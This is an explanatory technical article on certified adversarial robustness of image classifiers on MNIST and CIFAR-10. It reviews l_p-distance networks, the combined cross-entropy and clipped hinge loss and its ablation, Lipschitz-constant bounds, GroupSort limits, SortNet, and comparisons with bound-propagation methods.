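Zhang, Jiang and colleagues blame the l_p-relaxation. At p = 8 the scores can change much faster than the input does, so large margins are easy to reach. By the product bound, a margin of 80/255 then guarantees a radius of only 0.07/255. The hinge loss is nevertheless zero for such an image, so the image stops influencing the weights. As p rises, the scores can no longer change as fast, and the margins shrink. In the long training run, the share of images above the threshold dropped sharply as soon as p began to rise, and it never recovered. By then the gradients were becoming sparse, which made it hard to find better weights.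 On this account, a high threshold helps because more images keep contributing to the loss during the early phase.

### The combined loss

Their replacement adds two terms. For an image x with correct class y and scores g(x), the loss is

λ · CE(s · g(x), y) + min(max(1 − margin/θ, 0), 1).

CE is the cross-entropy loss, the standard loss for training classifiers:

CE(z, y) = log(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + …) − z_y.

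Cross-entropy has no threshold, so every image still contributes to training at p = 8. The loss keeps decreasing as the margin grows, though by less and less. It also depends on all ten scores, while the hinge loss depends only on the scores of the correct class and its closest rival.

The factor s is a learned number that starts at 1. Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores, and a distance network cannot enlarge its scores by enlarging the weights of its last layer, as an ordinary network can. With two classes and a margin of 48/255, the cross-entropy is 0.60 when s = 1, barely below the 0.69 for a tie, and 0.02 when s = 20. Rescaling the scores does not change the predictions, so the finished network does not need s.

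The second term is a clipped hinge loss. It is 1 for every misclassified image (one with a negative margin), falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to θ, and stays at 0 for larger margins. Misclassified images therefore get no gradient from this term. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ignore them deliberately, since an image that is still misclassified late in training is unlikely to become certifiable. Clipping also makes the loss more similar to certified accuracy, which counts all misclassified images equally, however negative their margins.

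Decreasing the weight λ shifts the emphasis from the first term to the second. For a perturbation radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, λ starts at 0.1 and decays exponentially to 0.0005 as p rises, roughly halving each time p doubles. It is 0 once p is infinite.

Cross-entropy probably drives most of the learning early on, whatever the exact value of its weight λ, which starts at only 0.1. This is because the clipped hinge acts only on images with margins between 0 and θ, which is 48/255, or 0.19, in these runs. That range is narrow at p = 8, where a single brightness step could move a score by about 0.48 in the PGD measurements.

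The table compares the two losses on the same architectures. The second column lists the smallest threshold that would suffice at K = 1, and the thresholds in the next two columns come from searches for the best certified accuracy.

| Dataset and epsilon | 2 · epsilon | θ, hinge | θ, combined | Certified, hinge | Certified, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 97.70% | 97.95% |
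| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 92.64% | 93.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 4/255 | 32/255 | 20/255 | 50.94% | 54.12% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 16/255 | 80/255 | 48/255 | 33.30% | 40.06% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 32/255 | 128/255 | 80/255 | 19.28% | 29.04% |

At 8/255, certified accuracy rises by 6.76 points to 40.06%, and the network is actually more robust, not just easier to certify. In a later comparison by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, a 100-step PGD attack left the hinge-trained network with 36.19% accuracy, so its true robust accuracy is at most 36.19%, while the new network's is at least 40.06%. Accuracy on unaltered images falls by 2.5 points, from 56.80% to 54.30%. At 16/255, certified accuracy rises by nearly 10 points and accuracy on unaltered images falls by 6.6 points.

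### Which changes mattered

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues compared five losses on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tuning each one separately.

| Loss | Accuracy, unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hinge, θ = 80/255 | 56.80% | 33.30% |
| Cross-entropy, s = 1 | 55.58% | 33.23% |
| Cross-entropy after subtracting θ = 32/255 from the correct score | 53.37% | 34.91% |
| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ fixed at 0.02 | 53.51% | 39.24% |
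| Cross-entropy and clipped hinge, λ decaying | 54.30% | 40.06% |

Most of the improvement appears in the fourth row, where combining the two terms with a fixed weight λ adds 5.94 points to the hinge result. Letting λ decay adds another 0.82 and makes training less sensitive to the choice of λ. With a fixed λ, certified accuracy fell to 37.67% at λ = 0.1 and 37.03% at λ = 0.005, where repeated runs also varied widely. With a decaying λ, all 20 tested combinations of starting and final values gave more than 39%.

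At λ = 0 the network reached 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes. The clipped hinge cannot train a network on its own because its gradient is zero for misclassified images, and nearly all images are misclassified at the start of training.

However, no row combines cross-entropy with an unclipped hinge loss, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of having two terms from the benefit of ignoring misclassified images.

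The first row also may not be a new run. Its two figures match the original results of Zhang, Cai and colleagues to the second decimal, and those came from 800 epochs of training, not 1,300. A separate control with the combined loss and only 800 epochs reached 39.61% certified accuracy, so the extra 500 epochs account for 0.45 points of the 6.76-point gain. There are smaller differences too, including the learning rate and the lack of weight decay in the later runs. Weight decay improved the results by 0.59 points in the original experiments, so dropping it is unlikely to explain the gain.

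The lower threshold is not the main cause either, since the combined loss still certified 38.31% at θ = 80/255, the value used with the plain hinge loss. On training images, the combined loss had its best threshold close to 16/255, as the theory for K = 1 predicts, and its peak certified accuracy was 10 points higher than with the hinge loss. The best threshold on test images was still three times as high, at 48/255. It should be somewhat higher than on training images, because margins tend to be smaller on images the network has not seen.

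### Was the large constant to blame?

The method of Zhang, Jiang and colleagues does not reduce the Lipschitz constant, although their abstract says it largely alleviates the optimization problem, "in particular, the unexpected large Lipschitz constant". Both losses use the same schedule for p, so the product bound is the same, and the average amplification measured at p = 8 was almost the same. At best, training with the new loss works better when the constant is large.

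Some evidence supports even that weaker claim. The margins collapse as p rises, and the best threshold for training images moves to about where it should be at K = 1. The ablation fits the explanation less well. If the main problem were that the hinge loss stops too early at p = 8, replacing it with cross-entropy should have brought a clear improvement, but it brought none (33.23% against 33.30%). Zhang, Jiang and colleagues respond that cross-entropy is the better loss early in training and the worse one late, so the two effects could cancel. Their design applies this idea through the decaying λ, which adds less than a percentage point.

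This explanation fits the MNIST results less well. The five-layer MNIST network has a product bound of 165 at p = 8, so certifying a radius of 0.3 at that stage would require a margin of 99. The hinge threshold was 0.9, too low by a factor of 110. The CIFAR-10 threshold of 80/255 was too low by a similar factor, about 114. Yet on MNIST, training with the hinge loss still reached 92.64%, and the combined loss improved on that by only 0.56 points, so a large constant early in training is evidently not enough to make the hinge loss fail.

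CIFAR-10 images are harder to classify than MNIST images. The hinge-trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified about a third of its training set, and a loss that rewards the average margin keeps training the network on those images. MNIST has few of them. Clipping would then help by shifting training toward images that can still be certified, whatever the initial value of K. This explanation is a guess, but it fits both the large jump in the fourth row of the ablation and the loss of accuracy on unaltered images.

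A direct test would keep the plain hinge loss and raise its threshold in proportion to K. For training with a known constant, Brau and colleagues write the hinge threshold as √2 · K · epsilon for the l_2 norm, and the l-infinity version is 2 · K · epsilon. Most networks they discuss keep K at 1, so the threshold can stay fixed. In a distance network it would start at 35.6 and fall to 0.063. Dividing each neuron's distance by d^(1/p) and leaving the threshold at 0.063 would be nearly equivalent, except for the scale of the gradients. Losch and colleagues divide the scores by K inside the loss for ordinary networks, but no reported run on a distance network uses either kind of scaling.

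The result might still be hard to interpret. At the start of training, the initial weights of −10 keep the amplification near an image below 10. Nearly every image could then fall short of a margin of 35.6, and the loss would again reduce to the average margin. Scaling the threshold with the measured gradient of the scores would avoid this. A run starting at p = 16 instead of 8 would also be informative, because the bound would start at only 24, although the gradients would be less evenly spread. All the training settings in both papers start at p = 8.

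### Later training methods

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues introduced the combined loss at the ICLR conference in 2022. Its 40.06% was the best result until later that year, when the same group reported 40.39% with SortNet, a generalization of the l-infinity-distance network. SortNet is trained with nearly the same loss, except that the hinge term is switched off for misclassified images instead of capped at 1. This changes the value of the loss but not its gradient.

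At each training step, SortNet also drops a random selection of each neuron's inputs and uses the largest difference among the rest. The largest difference overall is sometimes among those dropped, so over many steps the gradient reaches weights that it would otherwise miss. The random selection also acts like dropout, a common way to reduce overfitting, and it shortened an epoch from 18.9 to 14.0 seconds.

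The same paper reports that the earlier recipe worked poorly on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. A distance network trained with the combined loss certified 11.04% of test images at radius 1/255, compared with 16.31% for the older design with two ordinary layers on top. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues conclude that the strategy does not suit datasets with many classes. The network trained with the combined loss classified only 12.57% of unaltered test images correctly. If its training accuracy was similarly low, the clipped hinge provided a gradient on few training images.

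Brau and colleagues present a different loss that has become common outside distance networks, cross-entropy with a fixed amount subtracted from the correct score and a temperature that sets the scale. Apart from a constant factor, this is the third loss in the ablation, which gave 34.91% on the distance network. Its popularity elsewhere is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work with a rising p.

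More training data has also helped. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added images from a generative model to the training set and reached 41.78% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Across four architectures and two norms, accuracy rose by up to 5.28 points, with the largest gains for models that had a wide gap between training and test accuracy. One million generated images closed most of that gap, and after that, longer training helped most. The hinge-trained distance network had a gap of almost nine points (65.51% in training, 56.80% in testing), so some of its weakness may have come from too little data, which changing p or the loss would not fix.

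## Other networks under the l-infinity norm

An ordinary ReLU network with the layer sizes of the six-layer CIFAR-10 network and standard random weights has a product bound of about 2 · 10^11 under the l-infinity norm, compared with 568 for the l_p-distance network at p = 8. The ordinary network's true Lipschitz constant is far smaller than its bound, but it is hard to compute. Some designs avoid this computation by holding the constant at 1, and their certified accuracies vary widely.

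### The constant of a linear layer

A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a bias. The Lipschitz constant of a weighted sum is the sum of the absolute values of its weights, so the layer's constant is the largest such sum over the rows of the matrix. ReLU never enlarges a change in its input, so it contributes a factor of 1.

He initialization, a common starting point for ReLU networks, draws the weights of a neuron with d inputs from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2/d). The average absolute value of a normal variable is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, so a row sums to about

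d · √(2/π) · √(2/d) = 2√(d/π) ≈ 1.13√d.

| Layer type | 3,072 inputs | 5,120 inputs | Product for six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, He weights | 63 | 81 | about 2 · 10^11 |
| Distance, p = 2 | 55.4 | 71.6 | about 10^11 |
| Distance, p = 8 | 2.73 | 2.91 | 568 |
| Distance, p infinite | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first row uses typical row sums. The largest sum among 5,120 rows would be slightly higher, at about 84. Before training, an ordinary layer therefore has nearly the same constant as a distance layer at p = 2. Training can raise or lower the ordinary layer's constant but cannot change the distance layer's.

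### Why the product is so loose

If a perturbation matches the signs of one first-layer neuron's weights, that neuron's weighted sum changes by 63ε. The other neurons' weights have unrelated signs, so the contributions to each of their sums mostly cancel, and each sum changes by about 1.4ε. A typical second-layer neuron then changes by about 2ε, although the product of the two constants gives a bound of 5,000ε. To reach that bound, all 5,120 first-layer neurons would have to change by 63ε at once, with signs that match the weights of the same second-layer neuron. ReLU reduces the change further, because about half the neurons in each hidden layer output zero near a given input.

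The product bound is exact for a distance network because, at an input far above all the weights, the same perturbation is the worst for every neuron. In a linear layer, the weights fix the signs of each neuron's worst perturbation, so changing the input cannot align them across neurons.

For random weights, theory shows how much the product overstates the Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) proves upper and lower bounds that differ only by a constant factor, for wide ReLU networks with zero biases and one output. With d inputs and L hidden layers, the Lipschitz constant under the l-infinity norm is of order d · √ln(eL). The paper scales the first and last layers differently from those above. With He weights in every layer, the order becomes √d · √ln(eL).

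At a typical input, the gradient of such a network resembles a vector of d independent normal values. If every layer has He weights, the gradient's l_1 norm is again about 1.13√d, or 63 for a CIFAR-10 image, regardless of depth. The factor √ln(eL) comes from maximizing the gradient norm over all inputs. It grows by only an eighth from five hidden layers to ten, whereas each additional layer multiplies the product bound by 81.

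For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers, the theorem requires each hidden layer to have at least d · L^6 · ln(eL) neurons, up to a constant factor. With 3,072 inputs and five hidden layers, that is over 100 million neurons per layer if the unstated factor is 1. With random biases, the lower bound still holds, but the upper bound that Dirksen and colleagues prove grows with the square root of the depth. These results apply only to networks before training.

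### Estimating the constant after training

Even a rough estimate of a trained network's Lipschitz constant is hard to compute with a guarantee. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* relates the problem to finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no edges between them, which is among the hardest problems to approximate. If the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture, is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of s^(1−c) of the true l-infinity constant for any c above zero, where s is the size of the network's description. The best factor such an algorithm could guarantee therefore grows almost in proportion to s.

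This describes the worst case. The exact solver in the same paper averaged 69 seconds on small digit-recognition networks. A linear relaxation of the same problem took 0.23 seconds and gave a bound 39% too high, much closer to the exact value than the product of layer norms. On networks trained with synthetic data, however, the relaxation's bound was 362% too high.

*A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) bounds the formal Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network, a simpler quantity than the true Lipschitz constant. Each ReLU multiplies a small change in its input by 0 if the input is negative and by 1 if it is positive. The formal constant is the size of the largest gradient over all combinations of these 0s and 1s, treating each ReLU as independent of the others. It is never below the true constant, but it may be above it because some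 combinations never occur for any network input.

The formal constant is also hard to compute exactly, but semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimization over matrices, can bound it. For networks with one hidden layer, the resulting bound is at most 1.783 times the formal constant. This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because the formal constant ignores which settings an input can produce. The table shows results for one class score in networks trained on MNIST.

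| Network | Largest of 200,000 sampled gradients | Semidefinite bound | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 hidden neurons | 175 | 185 | 579 |
| 2 layers, 256 hidden neurons | 307 | 425 | 2,697 |
| 8 layers, 64 neurons per hidden layer | 1,131 | 8,327 | 82 million |

The true constant lies between the second and third columns, so the product bound for the eight-layer network is at least 9,900 times too high. For the distance networks at p = 8, the largest amplification that PGD found near images was about a third of the product bound, so that bound is at most about three times too high.

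The semidefinite bound is much sharper, but computing it took 330 seconds per class for the eight-layer network. The same program took 976 seconds for a network with a single hidden layer of 256 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network is much larger, with 5,120 neurons in each of its five hidden layers.

Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, propose two bounds that need only matrix products. The simpler one, K_3, replaces every weight with its absolute value, multiplies the layers' matrices together and takes the largest row sum. Each row sum adds up the contributions of all paths from the inputs to one output. K_3 improves on the product bound because it doesn't assume that every layer's largest row feeds into the next layer's largest row, but it still ignores cancellation between paths.

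Their second bound, K_4, recovers part of the cancellation. Each ReLU switch equals (1 + z)/2, where z is −1 or 1. With ℓ layers of ReLUs, expanding the product of all layers gives 2^ℓ terms. In some terms, several consecutive weight matrices have no z between them, so they can be multiplied before absolute values are taken. K_4 is the average of the resulting row-sum bounds. The method suits the l-infinity norm because replacing a matrix's entries with their absolute values leaves its l-infinity norm unchanged but may increase its l_2 norm.

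In 1,000 small random networks with three layers, K_3 averaged 55% of the product bound and K_4 averaged 29%. The formal constant averaged 14%, so K_4 was about twice as high as necessary. For one convolutional network trained on MNIST, K_4 reduced the bound from about 76,000 to 8,200. The improvement also depends on how a network represents its function. Pintore and Després built deep networks that approximate x² in two equivalent ways, and K_4 was exact for one construction but grew in proportion to depth for the other.

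None of these refinements could lower the global bound of a distance network, which is already exact. They could help only if adapted to a restricted set of inputs.

### Limiting the row sums

A designer can also prevent the growth by requiring every absolute row sum to be at most 1 and using activation functions with a constant of at most 1. The product bound is then at most 1. ReLU works badly under this constraint, partly because it discards changes in negative inputs. GroupSort, an activation function designed for Lipschitz networks, avoids this loss. It divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the values within each group. The usual version, MaxMin, uses groups of two and returns the larger value followed by the smaller.

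The certified results were nevertheless poor. Zhang, Cai and colleagues compare GroupSort with their l-infinity-distance network on MNIST at epsilon = 0.3:

| Network | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroupSort with limited row sums | 97.0% | 34.0% | 2.0% |
| L-infinity-distance network | 98.54% | 94.71% | 92.64% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the GroupSort figures come from charts in the paper that introduced it, and that network needed only 2.9 million operations per image, compared with 82.7 million for the distance network. But size alone seems unlikely to explain a 90-point gap between two networks with similar accuracy on unaltered images. At epsilon = 0.1, GroupSort certified 79.0%, so the method works for smaller perturbations.

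### The Boolean-function argument

In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues trace the problem to the limited row sums. They consider inputs whose d coordinates are each 0 or 1. Any two different such inputs are exactly 1 apart in the l-infinity norm, so a 1-Lipschitz classifier can in principle certify them all at radius 1/2. A network with limited row sums and activations that act on one value at a time can fall far short of this, even for the logical OR of the inputs.

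OR is 0 on the all-zero input and 1 on each of the d inputs with a single 1. Changing input i from 0 to 1, starting from the all-zero input, changes a first-layer neuron by at most |w_i|, so the changes over all d choices of i sum to at most Σ|w_i| ≤ 1. A second-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of first-layer outputs, with absolute weights that again sum to at most 1, so its changes over the same d choices also sum to at most 1. The same holds in every later layer.

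The network has two scores, one per class, so their changes total at most 2 over the d choices of i. For at least one i, the two scores together change by at most 2/d. The prediction must switch when input i turns on, so the margins before and after add up to at most 2/d. One of these margins is at most 1/d, and since K = 1, the certified radius at that point is at most 1/(2d).

For d = 3,072 inputs, the limit of 1/(2d) is about 0.04/255. Adding neurons or layers, or using a better activation function of the same kind, does not raise it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues extend the proof to every non-constant function that depends only on how many inputs are 1, such as AND, majority and parity. They also construct networks that reach 1/(2d), so the limit is exact.

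An l-infinity-distance neuron isn't subject to this limit. With all weights zero, it outputs the largest of its inputs, which is their OR if each input is 0 or 1. It can also compute an OR in which some inputs are negated and others ignored. For "x_1 or not x_2", ignoring x_3, the weights are (−1, 2, 1/2) and the bias is −1. If x_1 = 0 and x_2 = 1, the inputs differ from their weights by 1, 1 and 1/2, so the output is 1 − 1 = 0. In every other case, x_1 or x_2 differs from its weight by 2, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1.

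Any Boolean function can be written as an OR of terms, each of which is the negation of an OR of inputs or their negations. Two layers of l-infinity-distance neurons can therefore represent any Boolean function exactly, though some functions, such as majority, need exponentially many neurons at this depth. A deeper distance network can compute majority with far fewer.

Distance neurons also escape the limit at finite p. A single l_p-distance neuron with zero weights outputs 0 for the all-zero input and 1 for any input with a single 1. A second layer can turn this output u into two scores, u − 1/2 and 1/2 − u, which differ by 1 on each of these inputs. The first layer has constant d^(1/p) and the second has constant 1, because each of its neurons takes one input. The certified radius is therefore

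1 / (2 · d^(1/p)).

With d = 3,072 inputs, this is 0.18 at p = 8 and approaches 1/2 as p grows. At p = 1 it equals 1/(2d), the limit for networks with bounded row sums. Increasing p raises this value for the same reason it lowers the Lipschitz constant.

MaxMin can compute the larger of two values, so the argument needs a change for networks that use it. Each MaxMin step can double the total change over the d choices, since both inputs to a pair may contribute to one output. With M layers the total is at most 2^(M−1), and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues show that such a network must have an error of at least

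1/2 − 2^(M−2)/d

somewhere when it approximates the maximum of d inputs between 0 and 1. For four layers and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, this is 0.495. A network that always outputs 1/2 has an error of at most 0.5. According to the same paper, earlier work used MaxMin networks with no more than four layers because deeper ones were hard to train.

This explanation is less certain for the 2.0% on MNIST. In the OR example, the class depends on a single input, but two handwritten digits from different classes usually differ in many pixels. If they differ by 1 in each of k pixels, a neuron with weights of size 1/k on those pixels changes by 1 between them, which is as much as any 1-Lipschitz function can. The theorem proves that some datasets are impossible for these networks, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues infer that real images are difficult too. MNIST's nearly black-and-white pixels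 make the inference plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

### SortNet

SortNet combines weighted sums with sorting in every neuron. A neuron with input x, learned offsets b and weights w outputs

w_1 · s_1 + w_2 · s_2 + … + w_d · s_d,

where s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ s_d are the values σ(x_i + b_i) in descending order. The absolute weights sum to at most 1, and the activation σ has constant at most 1.

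The neuron's constant follows in three steps:

1. Suppose no input changes by more than ε. Adding b_i doesn't affect the change, and σ can't enlarge it, so each σ(x_i + b_i) changes by at most ε.
2. Before the change, at least k of these values were no smaller than s_k. Afterwards those same k values are at least s_k − ε, so the new k-th largest value is too. Exchanging the old and new inputs shows that it is at most s_k + ε.
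3. The weighted sum therefore changes by at most (|w_1| + … + |w_d|) · ε, which is at most ε.

When σ is the absolute value, the neuron's constant is exactly |w_1| + … + |w_d|. This constant is reached at inputs where every x_i + b_i is positive and the values are far enough apart that changing each by ε preserves their order. Moving each value up or down by ε, according to the sign of its weight, then changes the output by ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|). A layer of such neurons has constant at most 1 under the l-infinity norm, and so does a network of them.

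A SortNet neuron with w = (1, 0, …, 0) and the absolute value as σ is an l-infinity-distance neuron with weight vector −b. SortNet can also reproduce any GroupSort network on a bounded set of inputs. Sorting thousands of values for each neuron would make training slow, so Zhang, Jiang and colleagues use fixed weights w_k = (1 − ρ)ρ^(k−1), for some ρ between 0 and 1. If each value is kept independently with probability 1 − ρ, then w_k is the probability that s_k is the largest value kept. The largest value kept therefore equals the weighted sum on average, so training can drop inputs at random instead of sorting.

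When ρ is above zero, a SortNet neuron passes gradient to more than one input, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 − ρ^d, which never exceeds 1. An l_p-distance neuron can also pass gradient to several inputs, but its constant then rises above 1. On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the plain SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 56.67%, compared with 54.12% for the l-infinity-distance network trained with the combined loss.

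### Normalisation layers

Distance neurons need normalisation because distances are never negative. With 5,120 standard normal weights and an all-zero input, an l-infinity-distance neuron outputs about 4. The next layer adds to this, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues note that the outputs rise in proportion to depth.

Batch normalization would correct this, but it divides each output by the neuron's standard deviation s, which multiplies any change in the output by 1/s. If s = 0.1, the neuron's Lipschitz constant rises from 1 to 10, and five such layers could raise the network's Lipschitz bound to 100,000, so half the margin would no longer be a valid certified radius.

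Batch normalization divides by a different s for each neuron, and the neuron with the smallest s determines the layer's constant, even if the margins depend mostly on other neurons. Dividing by s would be harmless if every neuron in a layer had the same s and the next layer's weights were rescaled to match, since this only rescales the network. A certificate could still use the margin divided by twice the product of the layers' constants as its radius, but that radius might be very small.

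Zhang, Cai and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting a stored mean without dividing. The stored mean is the same for every image, so it cancels in the difference between two outputs and the constant stays at 1. Layer normalization, which is common in language models, instead subtracts the mean of the layer's outputs for the current input. If one of n outputs rises by ε while the others fall by ε, the mean falls by ε − 2ε/n, so that one output ends up 2ε − 2ε/n higher after the subtraction. When n is large, this subtraction nearly doubles the constant, even without division.

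### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

The main alternative to a Lipschitz design is bound propagation, which certifies ordinary networks one image at a time. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, computes a range for each neuron that contains every value it can take under the allowed perturbations. A linear layer multiplies the half-widths of these ranges by the absolute values of its weights. If every ReLU were active, this would give the same growth as K_3. But a neuron whose range is entirely negative always outputs zero and adds no width to the next layer's ranges, so the result can be much tighter for a particular image. Training on the computed ranges also tends to keep them narrow.

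The table gives results at 8/255 from the comparison that Zhang, Jiang and colleagues published in 2022.

| Method | Unaltered images | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds, 2018 | 50.99% | 31.27% | 29.19% |
| Interval and linear bounds, 2020 | 46.29% | 35.69% | 33.38% |
| Interval bounds with improved training, 2021 | 48.94% | not given | 34.97% |
| L-infinity-distance network, 2021 | 56.80% | 36.19% | 33.30% |
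| The same with two ordinary layers, 2021 | 50.80% | 36.51% | 35.42% |
| L-infinity-distance network, combined loss | 54.30% | 41.84% | 40.06% |
| SortNet, 2022 | 54.84% | 41.50% | 40.39% |

In 2021 the two approaches performed almost equally well, and the best result came from a network that combined them. Its distance layers limit how far each feature can move, and interval bounds certify the two ordinary layers on top. By 2022 the Lipschitz designs led by more than five percentage points. Most of that lead came from the new loss, since the architecture of the l-infinity-distance network hardly changed while its result rose from 33.30% to 40.06%.

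The ranking was different at 2/255. An ordinary network trained with a method called COLT and certified with an exact solver had the best certified accuracy in the same comparison, 60.5%, while the best SortNet model reached 56.94%. Certifying the COLT network took about 100,000 seconds (more than a day), compared with eight seconds for SortNet. At 8/255, COLT's certified accuracy was only 27.5%.

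In 2023, training with generated images brought the figure at 8/255 to 41.78%. Research on certified training has continued since, including De Palma's 2026 work on learning from empirically robust teachers, so the 2022 ranking does not show which approach leads in 2026.
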